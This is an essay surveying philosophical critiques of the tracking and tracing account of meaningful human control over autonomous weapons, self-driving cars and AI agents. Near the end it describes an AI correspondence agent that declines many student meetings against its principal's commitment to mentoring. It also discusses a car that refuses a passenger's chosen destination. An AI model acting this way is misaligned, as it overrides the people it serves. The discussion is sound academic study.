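# Critiques and rival conceptions of the tracking and tracing account of meaningful human control

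## What the tracking and tracing conditions require

Meaningful human control is human control over a machine that keeps people morally responsible for what the machine does. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Writers now also apply it to self-driving cars, surgical robots and recruitment software. Many governments and scholars agree that such control is worth keeping, but they disagree about what it consists in. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave one of the leading philosophical answers in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which proposed two conditions that a system must meet. The system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons (tracking), and what it does must lead back to a person who can understand both the system and their own responsibility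 for it (tracing).

### The phrase and the problem behind it

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by a British NGO, helped bring the phrase "meaningful human control" to prominence. The British government had promised in parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 found the promise too weak. Humans set at least some parameters for every weapon anyone envisages, so a promise of "human control" rules out very little. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had also called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors. Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful control over each individual attack. The operator and the planners would need adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects. A human would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people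 who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome.

People soon dropped the words about individual attacks. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that without them the phrase could refer to control over a weapon, some of its functions or an attack. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, treated "meaningful" as a placeholder for content that policymakers had yet to supply. As Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, this vagueness let diplomats talk without first having to define autonomy.

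The demand for control comes partly from a worry about responsibility. Ordinarily, Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004), we hold the operator responsible for the consequences of using a machine if it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible if it doesn't. Responsibility passes to the operator with the operating manual, which explains what the machine will do. Machines that keep learning while in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores images of the terrain it has crossed, learns from them which ground is easy, and one day drives into a hole. The operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle chose its route using data it gathered after landing. This is a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm but no human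 had enough control over the outcome to be fairly held responsible.

Matthias thought that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that people can stay responsible for a machine with a good deal of autonomy, given the right account of control. They look for that account in the philosophy of free will.

### Guidance control

The tracking and tracing account adapts a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The theory is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary, deterministic causes. Because compatibilism does not require a special human power outside the causal order, it allows that someone may still be responsible when the chain of causes runs through a machine. If responsibility did require such a power, handing a decision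 to a machine might by itself destroy responsibility for it.

Fischer and Ravizza call the control that responsibility requires *guidance control*. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains it with the example of a driver who decides to turn right, steers right, and the car goes right. Unknown to the driver, the steering has a fault that would have sent the car right even if the driver had tried to go another way. The driver could not have made the car go left, but still guided it to the right, which someone who sneezed and jerked the wheel would not have done. Fischer considers this enough control for responsibility, which he thinks depends on how the action actually came about. The theory calls the way an action came about its "mechanism", and means little more by the word than "way". Ordinary practical reasoning is one mechanism, and direct electrical stimulation of the brain is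 another.

Guidance control has two parts. First, the mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. In a suitable range of hypothetical cases where the same mechanism operates and the person has strong reasons, including moral ones, to do something else, the person must be able to recognise those reasons and act on them. An addict with an irresistible urge fails this test, because the addict may see good reason to leave the drug alone but would take it anyway. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, excuse such a person, provided the addiction is not the person's own fault.

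The standard is not especially demanding. Fischer and Ravizza also discuss Fred, an agoraphobic who has not left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding, but who would run outside if the house were on fire. His fear is strong but not irresistible. They consider him morally responsible for staying at home, though they would not be inclined to blame him.

The second part is ownership, meaning that the mechanism must be the agent's own. Someone could respond to reasons in all the right ways only because another person had secretly interfered with their brain. Fischer's example is *The Manchurian Candidate*, a story of clandestine mind control. The victim may reason smoothly, but the mechanism isn't their own, and Fischer and Ravizza compare a person under such direct manipulation to a marionette. To own a mechanism, a person has to take responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio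 and van den Hoven summarise this as requiring the person to see that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them morally for this, and to have suitable evidence for both beliefs. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision.

### From reasons-responsiveness to tracking

Fischer and Ravizza mostly had in mind mechanisms inside a single person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first extend the idea to mechanisms that include things outside the person. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that human thinking and deciding involve the body and its tools as well as the brain. If so, an autonomous system can be part of the mechanism through which people act. A commander who sends out an armed drone acts partly through the drone, so we can ask whether the commander and drone together would behave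 differently if there were good moral reason to do so, as Fischer and Ravizza ask of a mind.

To make that question more exact, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick wanted to know what separates knowledge from a true belief that merely happens to have good support. In the example they use, a viewer is watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. The viewer goes to make coffee, comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that Federer is the champion. In fact rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. Play later resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true and justified, yet it seems wrong to call it knowledge. On Nozick's account, a person S knows a proposition P only if:

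1. P is true.
2. S believes that P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe that P.
4. If P were true, S would believe that P.

The viewer fails the third condition because he would have believed that Federer won even if Federer had lost. Conditions 3 and 4 are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen if things were otherwise, so a run of correct beliefs is not enough to satisfy them. A belief that meets them follows the facts as the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature, which is what Nozick means by tracking.

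A commander might rely on a machine-based method, M, to find out whether children are present at a target. M tracks the presence of children when it would report them if they were there and would not report them if they were absent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require the system to track the moral reasons of the relevant people and put those reasons into effect. If the figures at the target were instead young men carrying explosives, who could in principle be a legitimate target, the facts and the commander's reasons would both be different, and the system's behaviour should change to match.

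Under the tracking condition, a system is under meaningful human control only if it is "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and people can demonstrate and verify that it is. This applies however many devices, models and layers of software separate a human from the final effect. A system that fails the condition may still be useful, but its behaviour resembles an action performed under the influence of a potent drug or a phobia, which the person's mind causes but does not rationally control.

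A system can perform well and still fail to track. For example, an image classifier learns from labelled photographs to tell wolves from huskies, and it sorts new photographs without a mistake. But most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not, and the classifier was responding to the snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. To track wolves, it would have to give the right answer across a great variety of circumstances, including wolves on grass and huskies in snow. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking unless the conditions encountered so far varied in the ways that matter.

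A system can meet the tracking condition without being perfectly responsive, so probabilistic systems can qualify. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will have to set a reasonable threshold of responsiveness for each purpose. For instance, they expect a healthcare robot to be more responsive to signs of a user's distress than a robot in a shop.

### From ownership to tracing

Philosophers of responsibility already used the term "tracing", and their standard example is a drunk driver. At the moment of the crash, the driver is too incapacitated to meet the ordinary conditions for responsibility. We still hold the driver responsible by tracing responsibility back to the earlier choice to drink, which the driver made knowing they would drive afterward. If someone had slipped a drug into the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

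The standard case involves one person at two different times. An autonomous system usually involves many people, as well as machines that make some of the decisions, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have to extend the idea. Their example is an airline pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system that can make the plane swerve in a split-second emergency. The pilot should check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will allow a pilot to do what the situation may demand. A pilot who neglects this check, and later can't avoid a collision because the system prevents it, is responsible for the earlier neglect. Since no pilot can check everything, pilots depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and responsibility may trace back to any of these people who failed in their duty. Designers in turn owe it to users to build systems that users can reasonably examine.

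The tracing condition generalises from this. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one who

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects and because of the role they occupy.

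The second clause applies Fischer and Ravizza's ownership requirement to a designer or commander and the machine they answer for. If no such person exists, the system is in the same position as the manipulated agent, however intelligently it responds to reasons.

The same individual has to satisfy both clauses. In one example, programmers know a weapon's limits very well but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility, but poor training has led them to overestimate what the weapon can do. The organisation as a whole has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, but no single member does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap here, even though nobody intended any misuse. They therefore want people in the chain who can foresee the harm and are motivated to prevent it, and they reject the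 idea that tracing is only a way to find someone to blame after an accident.

### What the account covers

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions for meaningful human control, but don't claim that they are sufficient. The conditions don't require the machine to have a general capacity for moral understanding, and they allow the controlling human to be far away from the action or to have done their part long before it. In their view, having a human in the loop is not enough for control.

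The conditions apply to a *sociotechnical system*, which is the device together with the people, rules, training and surroundings in which it works. Suppose a cockpit gauge always shows ten per cent more fuel than there is. The gauge tracks the fuel for the old crew, who know about the error and correct for it, but not for a new crew who haven't been told about it. People can therefore gain or lose control without any change to the device. Similarly, a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians might still be under meaningful human control on a road with separate lanes, where it never meets them. Remedies for problems with tracing include better training and licensing for drivers, and research into whether drivers can in practice do what the designers expect of them.

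Control in this sense does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict but uses it anyway to gain a military advantage. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons and to the battlefield features the commander wants it to respond to. The commander understands the weapon and is clearly answerable for the attack. They conclude that both conditions are satisfied even though the attack is unlawful.

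Even so, the tracking condition is not morally neutral. It requires the system to respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, and deciding which reasons are relevant means deciding which norms the system should follow. Two people could accept the condition and still disagree about whether a self-driving car meets it, if one thinks the car need only obey the written traffic rules and the other thinks it should also respect the unwritten conventions of the road. The definition requires the reasons to be human ones but does not specify whose they should be.

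## Whose reasons count, and whether the conditions are too vague

An engineer who wants a self-driving car to meet the tracking and tracing conditions has to decide whose moral reasons the car should respond to, how reliably it should respond to them, and how much a person has to know about the car to count as understanding it. The 2018 definitions leave these questions open.

### What the definitions leave open

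Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge much of this. They call meaningful human control "context- and norm-dependent", and they tell designers to begin by identifying the relevant people, the relevant reasons and the level of responsiveness that each situation requires. They suggest that a self-driving car should always obey the official traffic rules and sometimes also follow unwritten conventions that reflect road users' interests, though possibly not one driver's idiosyncratic version of them. This seems sensible, but it doesn't follow from the tracking condition, because a manufacturer that put the owner's wishes ahead of everyone else's could also claim that its car tracked the relevant human reasons.

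Their guideline for designers calls for tracking "in a sufficient number of occasions". It provides no way to work out whether, for example, a car that gives way properly to ninety-nine cyclists out of a hundred is responsive enough.

The word "understands" in the tracing condition is also vague. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether a person must know only how a system typically behaves or must have expert knowledge of its inner logic. Kozlovski thinks the framework is deliberately vague here so that people can adapt it to different kinds of system. But the two standards are very different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The general would need to know whether the weapon can comply with humanitarian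 law in that particular battlespace, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Someone who knew only how the weapon usually behaves could not answer those questions.

### Split knowledge and "at least one human"

This vagueness affects the account's own example, in which programmers don't feel responsible for a weapon and commanders overrate it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap there because no single person satisfies both clauses of the tracing condition.

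Their definition doesn't clearly support that conclusion. It requires a person who understands "or is in the position to understand" the system and their own exposure to blame. If the programmers would have realised on reflection that people could fairly blame them too, they were in a position to understand this. They already knew the weapon's limits, so they satisfy both clauses. Commanders who skipped a training course that was open to them satisfy both as well. There is a gap only if nobody gave these people a fair chance to learn, or if the condition requires actual awareness. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to lean towards actual awareness when they discuss commanders who, for lack of training, don't perceive the weapon's actions as their own. They say such a weapon may be outside meaningful human control however strict the commanders' legal duties are.

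Both readings have some merit. If being in a position to understand is enough, careless people cannot escape responsibility by staying ignorant. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want to prevent harm, which requires someone to be aware of the danger beforehand.

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) gives a civilian version of the case. A carmaker knows the limits of its driving system, and perhaps also how poorly people supervise such systems, but uses terms and conditions to shift responsibility to drivers. The driver accepts the responsibility but overestimates both the car and their own ability to retake control. Here it requires the same "(group of) persons" to have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, which is looser than the 2018 wording. If a group can qualify when some members have the knowledge and others have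 the sense of responsibility, then the programmers and commanders together would qualify, and the military example would no longer show a gap.

Requiring at least one human to have both the knowledge and the responsibility prevents an organisation from passing the test when these are split among different people. But an engineer who fully understands a weapon and accepts blame for it could satisfy the condition even if every commander in the field overrates the weapon. The definition doesn't require the engineer to have any power to stop the commanders, and it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility when several people qualify.

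### Robbins on the three words

In 2023, the philosopher Scott Robbins argued more broadly that people use "meaningful human control" as if its meaning were obvious, and so overlook many of the ways humans can lose control of machines. He analyzed the phrase word by word, without trying to find a single correct meaning.

"Meaningful" might describe the human. Someone who can't read X-rays is poorly suited to control software that does, however sober and attentive they are. The word might instead describe the control. Robbins cites research in which drivers alerted to take over needed on average 8 to 15 seconds to understand their situation, which is far too long in an emergency. He also discusses Eyal Weizman, who runs an organisation that investigates war crimes. The United States revoked Weizman's visa waiver after an algorithm flagged him as a security threat. The analyst did not know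 why, and told Weizman that finding out would require fifteen years of detailed travel history. A human was in charge of the case but had no way to check the algorithm's output. On a third reading, "meaningful" refers to the things that matter in life, such as judgements about what is good or beautiful, which Robbins thinks people should keep for themselves.

He finds five things that "human" could refer to. Designers choose which projects to work on and what data to train a system on. Operators use the system, and need enough information to correct its mistakes. Subjects are the people its decisions affect. Governments can regulate or ban it. Finally, "human" could describe a style of control, which a machine might exercise too, just as chess commentators sometimes call a human player's brilliant, unexpected move an "engine move".

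The word "control" leaves open what people are supposed to control. Robbins lists the training data, the inputs, the outputs, the settings in which society permits AI at all, and our conception of a good life. On settings, he favours confining AI within known limits. For one skin cancer detector, only ten of the 2,436 training images with a known skin colour showed darker skin. A doctor who knows this can give the detector's results less weight for a dark-skinned patient. Control over our conception of a good life is more speculative, and Robbins illustrates it by imagining schoolchildren who force smiles so that a machine will count them as engaged.

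Robbins's analysis is good at showing what a designer might forget. It raises the question of whose reasons count, but he leaves it to a future framework to establish which of these people should have control over a particular system.

### Whether tracking needs a human at all

Robbins places the tracking condition under the human-like style of control. He reads it as requiring the system itself to make decisions in line with human moral reasons, and he thinks a system could do this with no human involved in any aspect of a particular decision. He connects this with machine ethics, the attempt to give machines a capacity for moral reasoning.

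He is right that a particular decision need not involve a human, since a system can meet the tracking condition by tracking the reasons of designers or legislators instead of the operator's. But "human" in the 2018 definition refers to the people whose reasons the system must track. A machine that reasoned just as a person would, but ignored the reasons of everyone who designed, used or regulated it, would not meet the condition. The machine also does not have to be capable of moral reasoning. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that a system's responsiveness can come from the people who form part of it, or from clever design. For example, a car that never meets a cyclist because it has its own lane does not have to reason about how to treat cyclists.

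More seriously, Robbins notes that the account has two conditions but quotes and discusses only tracking. The tracing condition excludes a machine that exercises human-like control on its own, with no human who understands it and answers for it. Robbins's footnote to the passage only refers readers to Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for meaningful human control* (2022) for a discussion of what kind of reasons a system should track, so it doesn't solve the problem.

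### The people a system affects

The 2018 account already covers most of Robbins's candidates, since designers, operators and lawmakers all belong to the chain of people whose reasons a system may track. Subjects are harder to place, as his cycling example shows. When Robbins cycles through the city, he often looks drivers in the eye to make sure they have seen him, and he changes course if they haven't. Eye contact with a passenger in a driverless car wouldn't tell him whether the car had detected him.

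The cyclist does appear in both conditions. His safety can be among the reasons the car has to track, and he is one of the "others" whose moral reactions the responsible person must be able to understand. But he can't be the responsible person, because he doesn't design, program, operate or deploy the car.

Defenders might reply that this is right, since nobody wants to hold a cyclist responsible for a car. That is a good answer to anyone who wants the cyclist to control the car, but Robbins mainly wants him to keep control over his own movements, and for that he needs information. The car might track his safety perfectly and still leave him unsure whether it had seen him. The tracking condition requires that people be able to demonstrate and verify a system's responsiveness, but it doesn't specify which people. A regulator's test results could satisfy this requirement without helping the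 cyclist at a junction.

Engineers have begun to include the reasons of affected people in their models. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) represents the reasons of three stakeholders when a car comes up behind a cyclist, and one of those reasons is the cyclist's comfort. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) scores each path a car might take by how well it fits each person's reasons, then weights the scores to avoid "complete marginalization of any agent". This gives the cyclist's interests some influence, but someone other than the cyclist still has to choose the weights.

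### The proximity scale

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worried that, without further guidance, designers would choose "relevant" reasons arbitrarily. Their proximity scale orders reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. A driver's intention to steer right is at the near, or proximal, end. The plan to drive home is more distant, or distal, because it extends further in time and contains many smaller intentions. The laws and norms of a society are more distant still. Only the relative order matters, so an operator's intention to steer a Mars rover around a crater is still a proximal reason even if the rover responds to the command from Earth 14 minutes late. The scale also matches reasons to the people who typically have them, from drivers at the near end to governments and society at the far end.

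This helps to explain a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. The driver had a proximal intention to hand over control to the car and a more distal plan to arrive safely. The car responded to the first but not the second. It neither detected the lorry nor slowed to a stop when he ignored its warnings to stay alert.

To show how a car might handle conflicts between reasons, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple priority rule with two steps:

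1. Set aside every reason that conflicts with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that are left, respond to the most proximal.

In their story, Lucy is driving home in thick fog. She distrusts the autopilot and takes the wheel herself, which the car permits because her wish to drive conflicts with no more distal reason. She then fails to see a wrecked car in her lane. Driving straight on would conflict with her plan to get home safely, so the car cuts the engine and swerves around the wreck. Her neighbour John reaches the same spot on autopilot and wants to drive past without helping. His car disables the wheel and pedals and pulls over, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

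The rule settles whose reasons take priority, but only by adopting a policy, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge. Their rule favours safety and social rules over individual freedom, and they accept that designers could write another that did the opposite. Which reasons a system should track "remains a normative question", they write, and reasonable people may disagree about it.

This particular policy is also doubtful. Sometimes a driver mounts the kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass, which is technically illegal but arguably serves the common good. If the traffic law is the more distal reason, the two-step rule forbids this, unless the designers have also included a norm about making way. *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*, which draws on interviews with 18 experts on automated vehicles, proposes a more flexible ordering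 that lets a car depart from strict legal compliance when compliance would undermine a higher-priority value. A reason's distance from the act of driving is a poor guide to its moral importance. The scale is useful as a list of candidate reasons, though critics also dispute whether it ranks reasons or only intentions.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to a greater or lesser extent, so an engineer can say that one design is better than another without deciding how much responsiveness is enough. But a court needs a threshold, as does anyone else who has to decide whether a driver had enough control to be fairly held responsible for a death. *CARE-Drive* (2026) tests whether an AI model's driving decisions respond systematically to human reasons that the testers make explicit, but even with better measurement, somebody still has to choose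 how much responsiveness is enough.

### Four properties and a chain of control

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, ask directly how anyone is to define the relevant human in a given situation. They propose four properties that a system needs if it is to be under meaningful human control:

1. The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain*, a stated set of conditions, moral ones included, within which it may operate, and the AI stays within it.
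2. The people and the AI have compatible representations of the system, its setting and each other's abilities.
3. The relevant people have the ability and authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Carmakers already specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated car can function, such as types of road and weather. The moral version adds what the system ought to do. A hammer can be used as a weapon, for instance, but in most cases it ought not to be. One of the paper's main examples is a hiring tool that scores applicants' recorded video interviews. Its domain might include the employer's aim of reducing discrimination and the applicants' interest in controlling how they present themselves. This property therefore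 explicitly includes the reasons of affected people, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest finding out through interviews and workshops. It offers a procedure for answering whose reasons count, but it doesn't determine what to do when employer and applicants want incompatible things, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the moral boundaries to "remain blurred".

The properties help more with the tracing condition. Under the third, nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The carmaker's terms and conditions violate this by giving drivers a responsibility they aren't able to carry out. The fourth property requires awareness from everyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system's design, deployment or use, so the programmers of the weapon could no longer leave the matter to the commanders. Cavalcante Siebert and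 colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the 2018 condition did. The stronger requirement seems reasonable because it removes the ambiguity about actual awareness. How much technical knowledge each person needs still depends on the system.

In their view, a system that completely lacks one of the properties is not under meaningful human control. Their proposal doesn't settle how much is sufficient above that minimum, which they call a "critical question."

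Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, draws up a general plan of everyone who might influence a system, including its users, remote supervisors, designers, regulators and society at large. For each of them, the people applying the plan trace the chain of control down to the machine and check whether the person has the knowledge and ability to exercise it. Training and licensing can support this, and licensing gives "understanding" some practical content because a test has to specify what a person must know. Those applying the plan to a diagnostic tool would have to state whether the physician, the hospital or the supplier has ultimate responsibility for a diagnosis.

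Calvert believes the work deals with the old complaint about clarity. That is plausible for tracing, but Calvert admits that tracking is harder to capture and that people will have to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. The plan is to involve a broad range of stakeholders in design and evaluation, but it includes no rule for deciding between them. It classes passers-by as "external actors" in the machine's surroundings. They can affect how the machine operates, but designers learn about their experience mostly through pressure from society, often after something has gone wrong.

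## What kind of reasons a system must respond to

Designers need to know what counts as a reason, as well as whose reasons a system should track. Suppose a driver tells her car to turn left because she believes the hospital is on the left, when it is actually on the right. Her reason could be her belief about where the hospital is or its actual location. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous between the two and should concern the facts. He then argues that a condition about facts may not help establish who is responsible when a system causes harm.

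### Facts and states of mind

A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which someone acts, and philosophers who follow Donald Davidson take it to be a belief and a desire that together cause the action. Veluwenkamp's example is Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative reason. When nobody makes a mistake, the two match, because the person believes the fact that favours the action.

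One household robot could pack Alida's umbrella in her bag whenever she expects rain, and another could pack it whenever rain is on the way. Engineers would build the two robots differently, since the first needs a model of Alida and the second needs a weather forecast.

Earlier writers mostly described systems that respond to states of mind. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale ranks intentions, plans, goals, values and norms, and Veluwenkamp objects that none of these is strictly a reason. In a 2018 paper on truck platoons, Calvert and colleagues used "reasons" to mean "any factor that can motivate and explain human behavior". In 2020 Steven Umbrello wanted a smart home's climate control to vary with its users' moral *reasoning*, but Veluwenkamp would have it vary with their moral *reasons*, because people can reason badly.

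The original account doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted systems to adapt to "both mental states of human agents and features of the external world". The ambiguity has persisted despite Veluwenkamp's criticism. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) still describes tracking as recognising and executing human moral intentions. Kozlovski defends the loose usage because it lets designers include whatever matters in a particular setting. That makes it easy to list considerations, but it doesn't settle what the car should do when the driver is wrong about the hospital.

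A reason's distance on the proximity scale doesn't determine whether it is normative or only motivating either. A driver may plan to get home safely by a road that she doesn't know has flooded. Her plan is distal, but it gives her only a motivating reason to take that road.

### The argument from addiction

Veluwenkamp argues for normative reasons from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which gives the tracking condition much of its appeal. Fischer and Ravizza excuse the addict who can't act on her good reasons to stop taking a drug. Yet she does act on a motivating reason, because she wants a high and believes the drug will produce one. Someone under hypnosis also acts on beliefs and desires. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, both people would be in control of what they do. Fischer and Ravizza must therefore mean normative reasons, and Veluwenkamp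 concludes that the tracking condition must refer to them too.

This is convincing as a reading of Fischer and Ravizza. Some philosophers hold that a person's normative reasons depend on her motivations. But Veluwenkamp points out that several of them mean the motivations she would have under ideal conditions, so they wouldn't want a system to follow her actual ones.

The argument applies less clearly to machines. Fischer and Ravizza describe a person who can recognise reasons as well as act on them. A machine might respond perfectly to the facts while its users neither knew nor cared about them. The machine would behave well, but it is hard to see how those users would be controlling it.

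### An unlawful attack and a trip to the casino

The two readings disagree about the commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to her "(wrong) relevant moral reasons". Only a motivating reason can be wrong in this sense, since she may want an advantage she has no right to pursue this way, whereas a fact either counts in favour of the attack or doesn't. If there are civilians at the target, their presence counts heavily against attacking, but the weapon would attack anyway. On the normative reading, then, the weapon fails the tracking condition and isn't under meaningful human control, even though the commander is plainly guilty.

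A defender of the normative reading could say that military advantage is a genuine reason, even though the harm to civilians outweighs it. But if tracking one outweighed reason is enough, hardly any weapon will fail the tracking condition.

Considering the commander and the weapon together is more promising. Guidance control requires only the ability to respond to reasons, and an ordinary murderer has that ability but doesn't use it. The commander could have recognised the reasons against the attack and left the weapon in storage, which explains why she is guilty. But this shows only that she controlled the launch, not that anyone controlled the weapon afterwards. Someone who releases a venomous snake into a crowded room is responsible for the bites, but the snake isn't under meaningful human control. The normative reading can therefore describe the attack sensibly, provided its defenders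 accept that people can be responsible for harm done by a system they don't control.

Kozlovski worries that a car that tracked only normative reasons would interfere too much in people's lives. It might refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge, which seems right. But it might also refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino to gamble away his child's college fund. Kozlovski thinks this refusal would seem wrong, even though the trip is a terrible idea.

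Veluwenkamp could reply that an adult's choice of destination itself counts in favour of going there, even when the choice is foolish. The example is also not clear-cut, because the child stands to lose the money and, if the craving is irresistible, the gambler has no more control than the drug addict does. A better test would be someone who freely decides to gamble with her own savings. The normative reading can accept that the car should drive her. Kozlovski suggests that designers could handle such cases with a moral operational design domain. They could forbid the car to drive on lawns except in emergencies, and have it disregard the merits of a passenger's destination.

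### Can tracking show who is responsible?

Veluwenkamp's second argument concerns *agent-neutral* reasons, which are reasons for anyone, and *agent-relative* reasons, which refer back to the person who has them. If I should visit my mother because she is my mother, the reason is agent-relative. If I should visit her because the visit would produce happiness, the reason is agent-neutral, and I would have just as strong a reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it as much. Classical utilitarians, who think we should maximise happiness, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Many deontologists disagree. They might say that I have a reason not to steal, even if my stealing would prevent several thefts by others.

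The argument has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition can't play that role.

It follows that the account is incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

Veluwenkamp supports the first premise with Robert Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons, that a just war requires someone we can hold responsible for the deaths. He distinguishes whether the right person is responsible from whether we can know who that person is, and thinks the account should let us answer both questions. A weapon might follow the admirable rule of minimising casualties, but if it killed someone unjustly, we couldn't tell from the rule whom to hold responsible.

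For the second premise he cites the account's supporters. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying the people whose reasons a system tracks helps to establish who controls it. Calvert and colleagues hold drivers fully responsible to the extent that a vehicle responds to their intentions. The idea is attractive because it connects a person with an outcome even when that person did not directly cause it. But the 2018 paper presents tracking only as a necessary condition for control, and a necessary condition need not identify who is responsible. So the second premise is true of some versions of the account, but not obviously of the original.

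A numerical example shows why the third premise is plausible. Suppose a delivery van can't avoid an accident. On a dry road, braking in its lane has a 10 per cent chance of killing three people, while swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing one. On a wet road, the risk from braking doubles. Assume that classical utilitarianism is true and that only the deaths matter.

| Road | Expected deaths if the van brakes | Expected deaths if it swerves | Operator's reasons favour | Designer's reasons favour |
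|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 | 0.50 × 1 = 0.5 | Braking | Braking |
| Wet | 0.20 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.50 × 1 = 0.5 | Swerving | Swerving |

A van that brakes on the dry road and swerves on the wet one tracks the operator's reasons, but it tracks the designer's and everyone else's equally well. To tell whether the van tracks the operator or the designer, we would need a case where their reasons differ, and on these assumptions there is none. Motivating reasons don't have this problem. If the operator wants to arrive on time and the designer wants to avoid lawsuits, we can imagine changing one desire, leaving the other alone, and asking whether the van would behave differently.

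The argument strictly applies only if all the relevant reasons are agent-neutral, because someone who accepts even a few agent-relative reasons can use them to tell people apart. But less extreme theories still face the problem in practice, since the weightiest reasons in an emergency are usually to prevent death and injury, and almost everyone shares those.

### Same reasons, different roles

One natural reply is that the operator and the designer can do different things about the same reasons. Both have reason to prevent deaths, but the operator can slow down in the rain and the designer can test the brakes on wet roads. If the designer skipped the test, the designer is to blame. This is right, but it identifies the designer by role, knowledge and opportunity. The tracing condition deals with role and knowledge, and the answer doesn't depend on the van's responsiveness to reasons.

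Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give a more elaborate reply based on roles. They accept that tracking concerns normative reasons. In their example, an AI agent manages the correspondence of a research-group leader, who sets out in advance the rules and values it should follow and when it should hand a decision back to her. Over a week the agent declines many meetings, each for a good local reason, but most were with students who wanted supervision. The leader would reject this pattern because she is committed to mentoring. She has that commitment as a supervisor, and a duty of confidentiality as a member of her institution. Baum and colleagues argue that even if such duties ultimately rest on agent-neutral reasons, they enter her instructions through her roles, so the agent tracks *her* reasons.

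Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts the account to cases where someone holds a suitable role and the system acts for that person. The account fits a personal assistant well but is harder to apply to a car on a public road, because the car's owner, manufacturer and the traffic authority all have roles that give them reasons to prevent the same crash. It is also unclear whether tracking is what makes the group leader responsible. Baum and colleagues hold her answerable because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, which is closer to tracing.

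### Leaving responsibility to tracing

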